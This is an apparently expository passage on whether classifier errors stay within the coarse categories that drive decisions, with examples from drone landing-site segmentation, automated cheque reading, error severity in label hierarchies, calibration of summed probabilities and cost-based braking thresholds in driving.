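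A stricter monitor also rejected a spot if the classifier's output was uncertain between an allowed label and a forbidden one, such as "tree" and "road". It ignored uncertainty between two allowed labels, such as "tree" and "human". This monitor caught 90% of the unsafe spots but rejected 19% of the safe ones, and the landing spots finally chosen were slightly worse on average. A drone that rejects too many good spots may be left with a poor one or none.

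The basic monitor did worse in fog, catching only 66% of the unsafe spots. But in every condition tested, including fog, the full system chose safer ground on average than a drone that opened its parachute where it was.

The 2021 paper shows a harder case, a sunset photograph from outside UAVid in which the classifier missed large parts of the road. An earlier monitor, which looked for signs of uncertainty in the network, flagged much, but not all, of what the classifier had missed.

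In *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation*, Loera Ponce, Mercado-Ravell and colleagues (2024) measured how much grouping categories helps. They trained a network on pictures labelled with more than 20 categories, then sorted the categories into six risk levels, from 0 for ideal ground such as grass or gravel to 5 for people. The network gave 88.3% of pixels the right category and 89.8% the right risk level.

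They took this as a sign that decisions based on risk levels are more robust. But the error rate fell only from 11.7% to 10.2%, so about seven in eight misclassified pixels also had the wrong risk level.

The errors also tended to understate the risk. Grass and paving fill most of the training images and surround everything else, so the network often gave risky objects one of these safer labels. It got the risk level right for more than 90% of the safest ground but for less than 80% of the pixels showing people. In one image from outside the dataset, it labelled a car as a printed landing marker, which put the car at the lowest risk level. It also labelled an air vent as a person, but that error would only have kept the drone away from the vent.

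A good score on these pictures doesn't show that the system can avoid traffic. The labels include "paved area" but not "road", so confusing a road with a pavement doesn't count as an error.

### Different lines for different drones

The system in Banerjee and Faieghi (2026), *Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection*, allows a drone to land on a road if the road is empty. The system is designed for routine landings and uses three groups: "safe" for ground such as grass and walkways, "unsafe" for vehicles, people and obstacles, and "potential" for roads. It draws a margin of 20 pixels around each unsafe object. If the margin touches a road, the system rules out that whole connected stretch of road.

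The network was trained entirely on computer-generated cities and tested on part of UAVid. It found 87% of the road pixels, but 38% of the pixels it labelled road were something else. How much each error matters depends on the grouping. If roads are forbidden, the main danger is the 13% of road pixels that the network missed, because the drone might land there. If empty roads are allowed, the pixels wrongly labelled road can be dangerous too, because the drone might land on whatever is really there.

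Banerjee and Faieghi argue that the margins filter out doubtful areas, but a margin only appears around something the network has already classified as unsafe. They also found that in deep shadow the network sometimes confused buildings with dark walkways. Mistaking a walkway for a building only rules out a landing spot, but the opposite error could send the drone into a building.

Sometimes a category is too coarse for the decision even when the label is right. In *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began with the same kind of grouping. They counted hard surfaces and background as suitable for landing in aerial pictures of Potsdam, Germany, and bare ground and background as suitable in satellite pictures of Nanjing, China. People who checked the sites this method proposed judged only 57% suitable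 in Potsdam and 63% in Nanjing.

In some of the failures, the network chose the wrong label, such as soil for dense forest. But the researchers also point out that a lawn may be full of people, and that a school playground is a bad place to land at 10 on a weekday morning but perhaps an acceptable one at midnight. A classifier of ground types can't make that distinction, however accurate it is.

They therefore gave an AI model pictures of four candidate sites, along with the time and a list of nearby places such as schools. In 200 tests, it classed the best site as suitable and the worst as unsuitable about two thirds of the time. Without the list of places, it did so in 40% of the Potsdam tests and 44% of the Nanjing tests.

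de la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments*, object to a plain division into safe and unsafe for another reason. In a crowded city there may be no safe spot, and the drone then needs to know which one is least bad. Their system turns each label into a risk value from 0 to 4 and looks for low risk close by. It also remembers the highest risk it has seen at each place, so a road stays risky after a car has driven off. This protects the drone if the classifier recognises the car in one image and misses it in the next, though a false alarm lasts just as long.

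In simulated landings over real city video, the drone avoided high-risk objects in 90% to 100% of trials, compared with 45% to 86% when it chose a spot at random. But the researchers had no independent record of what was on the ground, and judged success with the same kind of segmentation, applied to the view from a fixed height of 30 metres. If the network had mistaken a road for a pavement from every height, a landing on that road would have counted as a success.

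### From a picture of a cheque to a sum

A cheque carries its amount twice, once in figures and once in words. Banks call the figures the courtesy amount and the words the legal amount. LeCun et al. (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, described an early commercial reader that used neural networks and processed several million cheques a day. A reader of this kind works in five steps:

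1. It finds the amount on the cheque. If it isn't sure where the amount is, it can keep several candidates.
2. It cuts the amount into characters. Handwritten digits often touch, so it makes more cuts than it needs and considers different ways of joining the pieces.
3. A neural network scores each piece as a possible 0, 1, 2 and so on.
4. The reader combines the scores into whole amounts and discards any that break the rules for writing a sum. For example, "$1,28" is not a valid amount.
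5. It accepts the best reading if its score is high enough, and otherwise passes the cheque to a person.

LeCun et al. trained these parts together, to reduce the errors of the system as a whole, instead of perfecting each part separately.

Suppose someone writes $1,200 on a cheque with an untidy last zero. The network gives the first digit 0.97 for "1" and 0.03 for "7", the second 0.99 for "2", the third 0.98 for "0", and the last 0.90 for "0" and 0.08 for "8". Multiplying the scores gives about 0.85 for $1,200, 0.08 for $1,208 and 0.03 for $7,200. A cheque reader that requires a score of 0.8 accepts $1,200, while one that requires 0.9 sends the cheque to a person.

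A small error rate per digit becomes a much larger one for a whole amount. If a classifier misreads each digit independently with probability e, the chance of at least one error in k digits is 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ. For five digits and an error rate of 0.83%, that is about 4%.

Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, tested neural networks on 10,000 artificial cheque amounts, each made from digits in one person's handwriting. The best network misread 0.83% of digits on a standard test and 332 of the cheque amounts (3.3%). Only 6 of those 332 misreadings broke the rules for valid sums. The same network misread 299 of 10,000 US postal codes, and 148 of those misreadings were codes that don't exist. Errors are easier to detect in postal codes because fewer than half of all five-digit numbers are real codes, whereas almost any string of digits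 is a possible sum of money.

The number of wrong amounts doesn't show how much money is at stake. A smaller network got 460 amounts wrong, compared with 332 for the larger one, but its errors added up to less money and its largest error was smaller. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, got 786 amounts wrong by a total of about $434,000, and a single $70,000 error made up 16% of that. All the classifiers Wagstaff tested overestimated amounts on average, which could overdraw the cheque writer's account.

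Wagstaff's digits were already separated, so the test left out the difficult job of splitting handwriting into digits. It also had no option to reject a doubtful reading.

### One reading, two decisions

Suppose a bank sends every cheque over $5,000 to a person for review and pays the rest automatically. The same reading now feeds two decisions, whether to review the cheque and how much to pay:

| Written | Read as | Sent for review? | Payment, if nobody corrects it |
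|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | $1,208 | No, correctly | $8 too much |
| $1,200 | $7,200 | Yes, unnecessarily | $6,000 too much |
| $7,200 | $7,208 | Yes, correctly | $8 too much |
| $7,200 | $1,200 | No, wrongly | $6,000 too little |

The review decision has two coarse categories, $5,000 or less and more than $5,000. Reading $1,200 as $1,208 is a within-category error, but the payment is still wrong. Reading $1,200 as $7,200 changes both decisions, but it also sends the cheque to a reviewer who may notice the mistake. The error in the last row is more worrying because it makes the payment wrong and also stops anyone from reviewing it.

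Ignoring the cents, a classifier can misread one digit of $1,200 in 36 ways. Only the five that turn the 1 into a 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 change the review decision. All 36 give the wrong sum, and the rules for valid amounts would catch only one, "$0,200". The review decision is therefore fairly well insulated from single-digit errors, although misreading a 1 as a 7 may be much more common than most of the others.

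When a bank pays a cheque, each amount has to be its own category, because the bank must pay the exact sum. Wagstaff drew amounts from $0.00 to $99,999.99, which makes ten million categories. The condition c(ŷ) = c(y) then holds only if the reading is correct (ŷ = y). The bank therefore has to protect itself by refusing doubtful readings and checking the figures against the words.

### Refusing a doubtful reading

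Rejection gives the machine another possible action, asking a person. It helps only if low scores go with wrong readings.

Choi, Paul and Singh (2026), in *CARLAR Influence*, tested this at the bank BNY on 243 difficult cheques from a public collection. The record for each cheque either had different amounts in figures and words or lacked one of the two. They compared two general-purpose AI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with Azure OCR, a text-recognition service. They accepted a reading of the figures if its confidence was at least 0.9. For every 100 cheques, their results work out as follows:

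| Source of the confidence score | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.4 | 31.2 | 14.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 23.5 | 42.8 | 33.7 |
| Azure OCR, GPT-4.1 run | 57.2 | 0.8 | 42.0 |
| Azure OCR, Claude run | 58.4 | 2.5 | 39.1 |

In the first Azure run, rejection removed about 7 of the 7.8 errors per 100 cheques, but people had to look at 42 of every 100 cheques, 35 of which the machine had read correctly.

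GPT-4.1's rejections were nearly useless. It rejected about 14 of every 100 cheques but had misread fewer than one of those. Its accuracy was 67.9% on all cheques and 63.5% on the ones it accepted. Claude was also less accurate on the cheques it accepted than on all cheques.

The researchers chose cheques with conflicting or missing amounts and counted a missing amount as zero, so these figures don't show how often banks misread ordinary cheques. Newer models may also do better. But the comparison shows that a confidence threshold is only as reliable as the score it uses, and a bank would have to test that score before relying on it.

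### Checking the figures against the words

The second protection is to read the amount in figures and the amount in words, then compare them. Suppose one reader gets the figures wrong on 3% of cheques, another gets the words wrong on 5%, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong on only 0.15% of cheques, and the error goes undetected only if both also give the same wrong amount. About 8% of cheques have at least one wrong reading, and nearly all of those would go to a person because the two readings differ.

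The comparison also catches cheques on which the writer wrote two different amounts, which can be a sign of fraud. In that case the amount in words prevails, according to Choi and colleagues.

All this depends on the readings being independent. A single AI model that sees the whole cheque may use one amount to guess the other. Choi and colleagues describe a cheque with 20 in words and 17 in figures, which a model might read as 20 both times. The bank would pay the correct sum, since the words prevail, but would not be warned that the amounts differed. If the model read 17 both times, the bank would also pay the wrong sum.

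On 124 cheques with two known, different amounts, GPT-4.1 reported matching amounts 9.7% of the time and Claude 4.0%. On 598 cheques from two Indian collections, the rates were between 4% and 6%. A match doesn't prove that the model copied one amount from the other, so the researchers hid parts of the cheques to test for copying.

When they blacked out the figures but left the words visible, and still asked for the figures, GPT-4.1 gave matching amounts on 71% of the 124 cheques and Claude on 52%. Blacking out the words had almost no effect on the full set of 243. The models seem to have used the words to fill in the figures much more than the reverse.

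Cropping the image so that a model saw only the figures when it read them worked much better. Matches on the 243 cheques fell from 5.3% to 0.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 5.8% to 1.6% for Claude. When the researchers instead cropped the image to the words and let the models read the figures from the whole cheque, matches rose to about 15% or 16%. Reading the two amounts separately therefore isn't enough if the model reading the figures can still see the words.

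A confidence threshold may not catch these cases either. In the test of confidence scores, GPT-4.1 gave matching amounts on 55 cheques, and its confidence in the figures averaged 95 out of 100 on those cheques, compared with 84 overall. An attacker can also defeat the comparison of the two amounts. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) reports altered cheques on which bank software misread both amounts as the same wrong sum.

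Reading the amounts on a cheque more accurately doesn't always make comparing them more useful. Choi and colleagues showed each model a table of ten worked examples before it read a cheque. Claude got both amounts right more often, and its false matches fell from 7.0% to 0.4%. GPT-4.1 also improved, getting both amounts right on 74% of cheques, up from 65%. But its false matches rose from 2.9% to 9.5%, so the comparison missed more of the disagreements that would have sent a cheque to a person.

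## Where a deep classifier's errors fall

The second premise of the insulation argument is that the classifier's errors stay inside coarse categories. Such errors can be harmless for a car or a drone, but not for a bank that has to pay an exact sum. Real classifiers' wrong labels don't always stay within the right category, but they fall there much more often than they would by chance. How much more often depends heavily on the objects and categories.

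### How many errors stay inside by chance

If a classifier picked its wrong labels at random, some would still fall in the right category. With equally sized categories, about half would if there were two categories and about 5% if there were twenty. A classifier with 60% of its errors in the right category has therefore done little better than chance if there are two categories, but very well if there are twenty.

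The exact figures are slightly lower, because an error can't land on the correct label. If a category has m of the n labels, a random wrong label for one of its members stays in the category with probability (m − 1)/(n − 1). CIFAR-10, the collection of small pictures that Ma and colleagues used, has six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. A random error on an animal stays among the animals 5 times in 9, and one on a vehicle stays among the vehicles 3 times in 9. If errors are equally common for all ten labels, 47% stay in the correct category. CIFAR-100, a companion collection, has 20 categories of five labels each, so the probability is 4/99, or about 4%.

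An unbalanced set of test images can also make a classifier look better than it is. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 18 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Half the pictures in one test showed chordates, the group that includes all animals with backbones. A program that answered "chordate" every time would have scored 50%, and three of the models scored less than that. Similarly, a classifier could easily get the category right on a road where nearly everything is a vehicle.

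### Measurements from 2021

Ma and colleagues counted how many of a network's wrong labels were still in the right category. For a standard network on unaltered images, the share was 84% on CIFAR-10 and 34% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 share is about eight times what chance predicts, while the CIFAR-10 share is less than twice. A decision module would still do better with the CIFAR-10 results, because only 16% of those errors crossed a category boundary, compared with two thirds on CIFAR-100.

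Neither figure applies directly to driving. CIFAR-100 puts buses in the same category as bicycles but puts streetcars in a different one, so mistaking a bus for a bicycle counts as an error within the category, while mistaking it for a streetcar counts as an error outside it. A driver would probably consider the bicycle error worse.

Ma and colleagues also altered the pictures to make the network fail, without aiming for a particular wrong label. The shares hardly changed, at 80% and 37%. Attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label are a different problem. Two networks trained to resist the untargeted attacks did no better on CIFAR-10 and only slightly better on CIFAR-100.

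Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied the same question on a much larger scale. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. They began with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly, altered them to fool one network, and tried the results on the others. This produced 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred between networks. In 71% of these, the new label was already among the five that the fooled network had ranked highest for the original photograph.

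They then used ImageNet's hierarchy of labels to see which examples had stayed in their group. The last column shows what random wrong labels would give:

| Group | Labels in group | Stayed in group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All living things | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% |
| Dogs and their relatives | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |
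| Cats and their relatives | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

Errors on dogs tend to stay among dogs, partly because ImageNet has so many breeds that there is nearly always another dog to confuse them with. Hoofed mammals beat chance by a wider margin, but more than half of their altered pictures still got labels outside the group. Wider groups contain more of the errors. For example, 86% of altered mammal pictures still got a mammal label. This helps a designer only if all mammals call for the same action.

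Ozbulak and colleagues also found that errors on pictures of living things stayed within the same group considerably more often than errors on pictures of artefacts. Vehicles and road signs are artefacts, so the figures for dogs probably overstate how often errors would stay within a group on the road. The study also used old networks, beginning with AlexNet from 2012, and tested them only on deliberately altered pictures.

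### Fewer mistakes, but not milder ones

Mistake severity is a finer measure than counting errors as inside or outside a category, because it accounts for how far outside they fall. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues revived it in *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) and credited it to the papers that introduced ImageNet in 2009 and 2010.

The measure uses a tree of labels. The severity of an error is the height of the lowest point in the tree above both the right label and the wrong one. Suppose "car" and "van" join at "vehicle", one step up, and vehicles and pedestrians join at "road user", two steps up. Calling a car a van has a severity of 1, and calling it a pedestrian has a severity of 2. Each step up can multiply the number of labels that the classifier might have confused, so a rise from 2 to 3 is more serious than the one-point difference makes it seem.

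The organisers of the ImageNet competition dropped the measure of mistake severity after finding that it ranked the entries in the same order as ordinary accuracy. Bertinetto and colleagues later compared well-known networks from the years that followed. Newer networks made far fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were about as severe as before. They suspected that severity had not improved partly because few training methods took account of how labels are related.

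Better accuracy still helps a decision module, because a classifier that makes fewer errors usually makes fewer that cross a boundary. But an accurate classifier's rare mistakes may be bad ones. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification* gives an example from food photographs.

The 2025 paper tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions, on pictures of 101 dishes. With one set of descriptions, CLIP classified 91% of them correctly, but its mistakes had an average severity of 2.5 in a tree only 4 steps high.

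Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* that average severity can also mislead. Suppose one network makes ten mistakes, all of severity 4, and a second makes the same ten plus ten more of severity 1. The second network's average severity is 2.5, which looks better than the first's 4, but it makes more mistakes and avoids none of the severe ones.

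Karthik and colleagues found that several methods for making mistakes milder had mostly lowered the average severity by adding mild mistakes. For example, on a set of ImageNet pictures with a class tree 13 steps high, one of Bertinetto and colleagues' methods cut the average severity of a mistake from 6.97 to 6.58 but raised the error rate from 31.6% to 37.2%. Averaged over all the pictures, with correct answers counted as zero, severity rose from 2.20 to 2.45.

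The share of errors that stay inside a category has the same weakness, because a classifier can raise that share by making additional harmless errors. A designer should therefore also check how many objects in every thousand the classifier puts in the wrong category.

### Newer models

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 come mostly from biology, which has a ready-made hierarchy. In *WoodBR-Cross*, Casanova, Gontijo and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify 20 species of tree from microscope photographs of their wood. When the networks misidentified a tree that was not in their training data, the wrong answer was a species from the right genus, the group of closest relatives, in 42% to 56% of cases, compared with about 5% for random wrong answers. It was from the right subfamily, a much broader group, in 76% to 84% of cases, compared with 50% to 55% by chance.

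One network scored 0.97 out of 1 on photographs of trees when its training set included other photographs of the same trees, but only 0.80 when it didn't. A car maker that tested its classifier on streets from its training data could similarly overestimate how well the classifier would do on new streets.

General-purpose models also do better on broad groups than on exact names. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026), models small enough to run on a field device named the right species for 37% to 44% of pictures and the right order, a broad group such as the carnivores, for 77% to 80%. So about six in ten of their wrong answers were still in the right order. When the models could answer freely, 5.9% to 9.6% of their answers named species that don't exist. Some of these names had a real genus, but others didn't fit any category, so a decision module would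 need a separate rule for those.

It's less clear whether larger models make milder mistakes. Rayeed and colleagues asked each model for the scientific name of an organism and, separately, for its biological class, such as mammals or birds. A larger version of InternVL3 gained 18.7 percentage points on the class but only 6.5 on the name. Assuming that a model that gets the name right also gets the class right, the share of wrong names that came with the right class rose from about 43% to 61%. But by the same calculation, that share fell from about 60% to 49% in a larger version of another model, Qwen3-VL, which got better at names and worse at classes.

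These percentages are rough because the assumption behind them sometimes fails. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026) notes that vision-language models often get a middle level of the hierarchy wrong even when they get the finest level right. Rayeed and colleagues tested only models with public weights and at most 38 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models may behave differently.

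Results on medical images are less encouraging. Liu and Zhuang (2026), in *H2EDL*, built a classifier that works down a hierarchy one choice at a time, which should keep its errors close to the right answer. On images of skin lesions with 40 possible diagnoses, only 30% of its wrong diagnoses were in the right main class of lesion. Across the methods they compared, a single broad choice among four options accounted for 70% to 74% of the wrong diagnoses. Most errors therefore occurred high in the hierarchy, where an insulated decision would need the classifier to be reliable.

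The same design did better on photographs of aircraft. When it got the exact variant wrong, it still had the right manufacturer 46.2% of the time, compared with 38.9% for an ordinary network of about the same accuracy. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) found a larger difference for diatoms, which are microscopic algae. An ordinary network and one trained on the hierarchy each misidentified 67 pictures, but the ordinary network named the right genus in 45 and the hierarchical one in 62. So two classifiers with identical accuracy can differ greatly in how many of their errors cross a boundary between groups, although 67 errors is a small sample.

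A system's design can partly determine where a vehicle classifier's errors fall. In *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification*, Padmanaban and Feng (2026) used one network to find cars and trucks in roadside video and a second to sort them into six body types, such as minivan and SUV. The second network only has labels for vehicles, so it can mislabel a minivan as an SUV but not as a road sign. Only the first network can confuse a vehicle with something else.

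Padmanaban and Feng built the system to study risks to cyclists, so it can't put different vehicle body types in one category. Research they cite found that a pedestrian or cyclist has 44% higher odds of dying when struck by an SUV than by a passenger car. Confusing the two would therefore distort their results, even though the same error would be harmless if the task were only to keep a distance.

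Some apparent errors are mistakes in the test. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that models tend to get wrong. For the five most accurate of 103 models, 42% to 48% of the errors fell on pictures whose official label was wrong or doubtful. If a picture of a van is labeled "traffic light", a classifier that answers "van" appears to have made a serious cross-category error. Such cases can distort the error count more for better classifiers.

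### Looking alike and belonging together

Networks classify by appearance, so they tend to confuse things that look alike. Many of their errors stay inside groups based on meaning or ancestry because related things often look alike, though some related things look different and some unrelated things look similar.

In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), a classifier of African animals confused both close and distant relatives in images from camera traps, which photograph passing wildlife automatically. It named the right species in 90% of images from places it had not been trained on. Its most common errors included confusing vervet monkeys with baboons, which belong to the same family. It also labelled 90 spotted hyenas as jackals and 76 aardvarks as giant pangolins. Hyenas look rather like dogs but are more closely related to cats, and aardvarks and pangolins aren't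 closely related. Many of these errors came from infrared pictures taken at night, where colour can't help distinguish species.

In another test, Rayeed and colleagues showed models two photographs and asked whether both were of the same animal. For the hardest version, the researchers deliberately chose pairs of different animals that looked very similar and pairs of the same animal that looked different. Seventeen of the 18 models did worse than guessing, as did a specialised program for recognising individual animals. These systems relied on overall resemblance and missed the markings that identify an individual.

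Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, proposed measuring closeness in meaning and closeness in appearance separately. They used the distance between two words in a hierarchy for meaning and the network's last layer for appearance. That layer has a list of numbers for each label, which works as a template, and two labels are close in appearance if their templates point in nearly the same direction. In one of their examples, an attack changed the network's label from "mixing bowl" to "eggnog". A drink and a bowl are different kinds of thing, but pictures of eggnog always have something like a bowl in them.

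A coarse category groups classes by the action they call for, which may not match their similarity in appearance or meaning. *YOLO-APD* (2025) tested a detector for road scenes that mistook 7% of motorbikes for bicycles and 7% of "30" speed-limit signs for "60" signs. Both pairs are similar in appearance and meaning, but a car that reads 60 for 30 will drive too fast. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives its worst severity rating to a similar error, reading 30 as 80.

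An experiment by Bertinetto and colleagues suggests that there are limits to training a network so that its errors follow whatever categories a decision needs. They randomly shuffled the labels in their label tree and trained networks to respect the shuffled version. Measured by the shuffled tree, the networks' mistakes were much more severe than mistakes had been when measured by the real one. It is sensible to put trees and walls in one category because a car should avoid both, but doing so doesn't make a network any more likely to confuse a tree with a wall than with a person.

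### Rare groups behind a good average

Suppose a classifier makes 200 errors on vehicles, 190 of them on cars and vans and 10 on horse-drawn carriages. In 10 of the car and van errors and 8 of the carriage errors, it labels the vehicle as something other than a vehicle. Overall, 91% of the errors stay within the vehicle category, but most of the carriage errors do not.

Real classifiers show similar differences. Casanova and colleagues' network mislabelled 26.6% of the pictures of *Vouacapoua americana*, a South American tree. It labelled most of the mislabelled pictures as one species from another genus, so over three quarters of its errors on this tree named the wrong genus, compared with about half of its errors across all the trees in the test.

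Part of the reason may be that some categories contain only one label. The 20 species belong to 14 genera, so at least eight of the genera have only one species in the collection. When a category has a single label, every misclassification of one of its members puts that member in a different category. The same is true of the pedestrian in the sidewalk example, because "pedestrian" was the only label that called for stopping.

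Rare things are also harder to place in a broad group. In *FishNet++* (2025), GPT-4o named the right family for 53.6% of pictures of common fish species but only 37.4% of pictures of rare ones. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* tested small models that nearly always missed the mule deer, often because they mistook it for a close relative. Those answers would have been correct if the models had only needed to say "deer". The models also missed most aardvarks, but their wrong answers were scattered over unrelated animals, so no sensible category could have contained them.

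All these groups have their own labels, so a tester can find them in a confusion matrix. A group without its own label is harder to find, a problem that researchers in medical imaging call hidden stratification. For example, the label "collapsed lung" covers both untreated patients and patients whom doctors have already treated by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The tube shows up on an X-ray, and a network could learn to detect it instead of the collapsed lung. If most of the test patients had a drain, the network would score well but miss the collapsed lung in many untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

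The confusion matrix would have one row for all of these patients, so the good results would hide the bad ones. Someone would have to sort the X-rays by whether there is a drain and count the errors again. A row for "van" could hide a similar problem with vans that carry ladders or have their doors open, and a tester who didn't think to sort them that way would miss it.

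## Getting a reliable coarse category out of a fine classifier

A confusion matrix counts only the top label for each image. Most deep classifiers also compute a probability for every other label, and how engineers turn those probabilities into a coarse category can determine whether an error in the fine label also makes the category wrong.

Suppose a camera picks up a thin upright shape at the roadside. The classifier gives it 0.40 for "pole", 0.35 for "pedestrian" and 0.25 for "cyclist". The car has to stop for a pedestrian or a cyclist, so those two labels form one coarse category, "person", and "pole" forms another. If the classifier passes on only its top label, the decision module receives "pole" and the car drives on. If the classifier first adds up the probabilities in each category, the module receives "person" at 0.60 and the car brakes.

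"Pole" is the top label because the classifier has two labels for people and only one for poles. With separate labels for adults, children and wheelchair users, it would split the same 0.60 into even smaller shares. Adding up the probabilities in each category can change the chosen category only when the classifier is unsure enough that no label has a probability above one half, because a label above one half already gives its category the largest sum.

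### Why adding up is better on average

If the probabilities are trustworthy, about 60 of every 100 objects that receive these three numbers are people and about 40 are poles, so calling them all people gives the right category more often than calling them all poles.

Adding up is still wrong for the 40 poles, where the top label would have been right, so the car brakes unnecessarily. No other way of combining the three numbers could separate these poles from the people in this group, because the classifier gave them all the same three.

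A classifier is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to labels match how often those labels are correct. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. This version of the definition covers only the top label. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) distinguishes it from classwise calibration, which applies the same test to each label separately, and from full multiclass calibration, which applies it to the whole list of probabilities.

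Even classwise calibration doesn't make it safe to add probabilities up. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, point out that a classifier's probabilities for "cat" and "dog" can each be calibrated while their sum is far from calibrated. These invented counts show how that could happen on a road, with 100 objects in each row:

| Probabilities given | Sum for "person" | Actual pedestrians | Actual cyclists | Actual people |
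|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 0.2, cyclist 0.2 | 0.4 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Pedestrian 0.2, cyclist 0.4 | 0.6 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Pedestrian 0.4, cyclist 0.2 | 0.6 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Pedestrian 0.4, cyclist 0.4 | 0.8 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Of the 200 objects with a pedestrian probability of 0.2, 40 (20%) are pedestrians, and of the 200 with a probability of 0.4, 80 (40%) are. The cyclist probabilities are equally accurate. But only 40% of the objects whose two probabilities sum to 0.6 are people, compared with 60% of those whose probabilities sum to 0.4. A module that treated every object with a sum above 0.5 as a person would be wrong more often than right in the first three rows.

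Gopalan and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed to test the whole list for calibration grows exponentially with the number of labels. They proposed a weaker standard that keeps the sum for any group of labels close to calibrated and is much faster to check. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) instead requires only that the probabilities be good enough for anyone choosing among a limited number of actions. That suits a decision module, but Gopalan and colleagues argue that the general problem behind it probably can't be solved efficiently.

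A designer who has already fixed the coarse categories only has to add up the probabilities of the fine classes in each category on test images and check the sums against the true categories. For example, objects whose probabilities for the "person" classes add up to about 0.6 should be people about 60% of the time. If the categories change with the manoeuvre, each grouping needs its own check.

### How well calibrated networks are

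Early deep networks were usually overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer ones were right more often than their confidence suggested. One of them, ConvNeXt, labelled 86.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly, with an average gap of 0.094 between its confidence and its accuracy. An older network, the Vision Transformer, was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its gap was only 0.038.

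Temperature scaling divides all of a network's scores by the same constant before the softmax step. This correction cut the gap to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

These figures cover only the top label, so they don't show how accurate the category sums are. Temperature scaling never changes which label scores highest, but it can change which category has the largest sum. If a designer corrected an underconfident network by dividing its scores by one third, the roadside shape would get 0.52 for "pole", 0.35 for "pedestrian" and 0.13 for "cyclist". The sum for "person" would drop from 0.60 to 0.48, and the module would receive "pole".

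A correction tuned on ordinary pictures can also widen the gap on unusual ones. When Hekler and colleagues tested a network called EVA on badly corrupted pictures, temperature scaling increased its gap by up to 0.034. Something similar could happen with pictures from a car's camera in fog or heavy rain.

### When a small chance is enough to brake

The most likely category isn't always the one to act on. Suppose braking for nothing costs 1, hitting a person costs 100, and the right action costs nothing. If the probability of a person is p, the average cost of braking is (1 − p) × 1 and the average cost of driving on is p × 100. Braking is cheaper if

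100p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/101, or about 1%.

Under the expected-loss rule, the car should brake once p exceeds the loss from needless braking divided by the sum of the two losses. For the roadside shape, the expected loss is 0.40 if the car brakes and 60 if it drives on.

The car should also brake if the classifier gives 0.97 for "pole", 0.02 for "pedestrian" and 0.01 for "cyclist", although "pole" has by far the highest probability however the categories are grouped. An interface that adds the probabilities but reports only the most probable category would therefore still omit the 0.03 probability of a pedestrian or cyclist, which the module needs to decide whether to brake. Adding the probabilities also matters near the threshold, because 0.006 for "pedestrian" and 0.006 for "cyclist" together justify braking, though neither is enough alone.

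If the car brakes at a probability of 1%, it brakes unnecessarily about 99 times for every time a person is there. If sudden braking might cause a rear-end collision, a loss of 1 for unnecessary braking could be far too low. Raising it to 10 moves the threshold to about 9%. The losses also depend on speed, and they may differ for pedestrians and cyclists, in which case the module needs the two probabilities separately.

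A low threshold also requires very good calibration. A calibration error of 0.016 hardly matters when the probability is 0.60, but it is larger than a threshold of 0.01. Testing calibration at such low probabilities is also slow, because it takes many examples. Among 1,000 objects that each have a 1% chance of being a person, we expect 10 people, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 4 to 16.

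### Giving a broader answer

A classifier can give a broader category when it is unsure of the exact object. Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes*, give the example of someone who can't tell a pistol from an assault rifle but can respond appropriately by knowing that the object is a gun.

*Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause and colleagues, 2012) presented an early version for large image collections. It arranges labels in a tree, with "entity", which covers everything, at the top. The probability p of a broad answer is the sum of the probabilities of the exact labels under it. Each answer also has a reward r for the information it gives. If there are n exact labels and an answer covers m of them, r = log₂ n − log₂ m. The reward is highest for an exact label and zero for "entity".

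The classifier picks the answer with the largest value of

(r + λ) × p

where λ sets how cautious it is. When λ is zero, exact answers are attractive because they earn more. As λ grows, the differences in reward matter less and the classifier moves towards broad answers that are almost certainly right. Deng and colleagues searched for the λ that gave the accuracy they wanted on held-out pictures.

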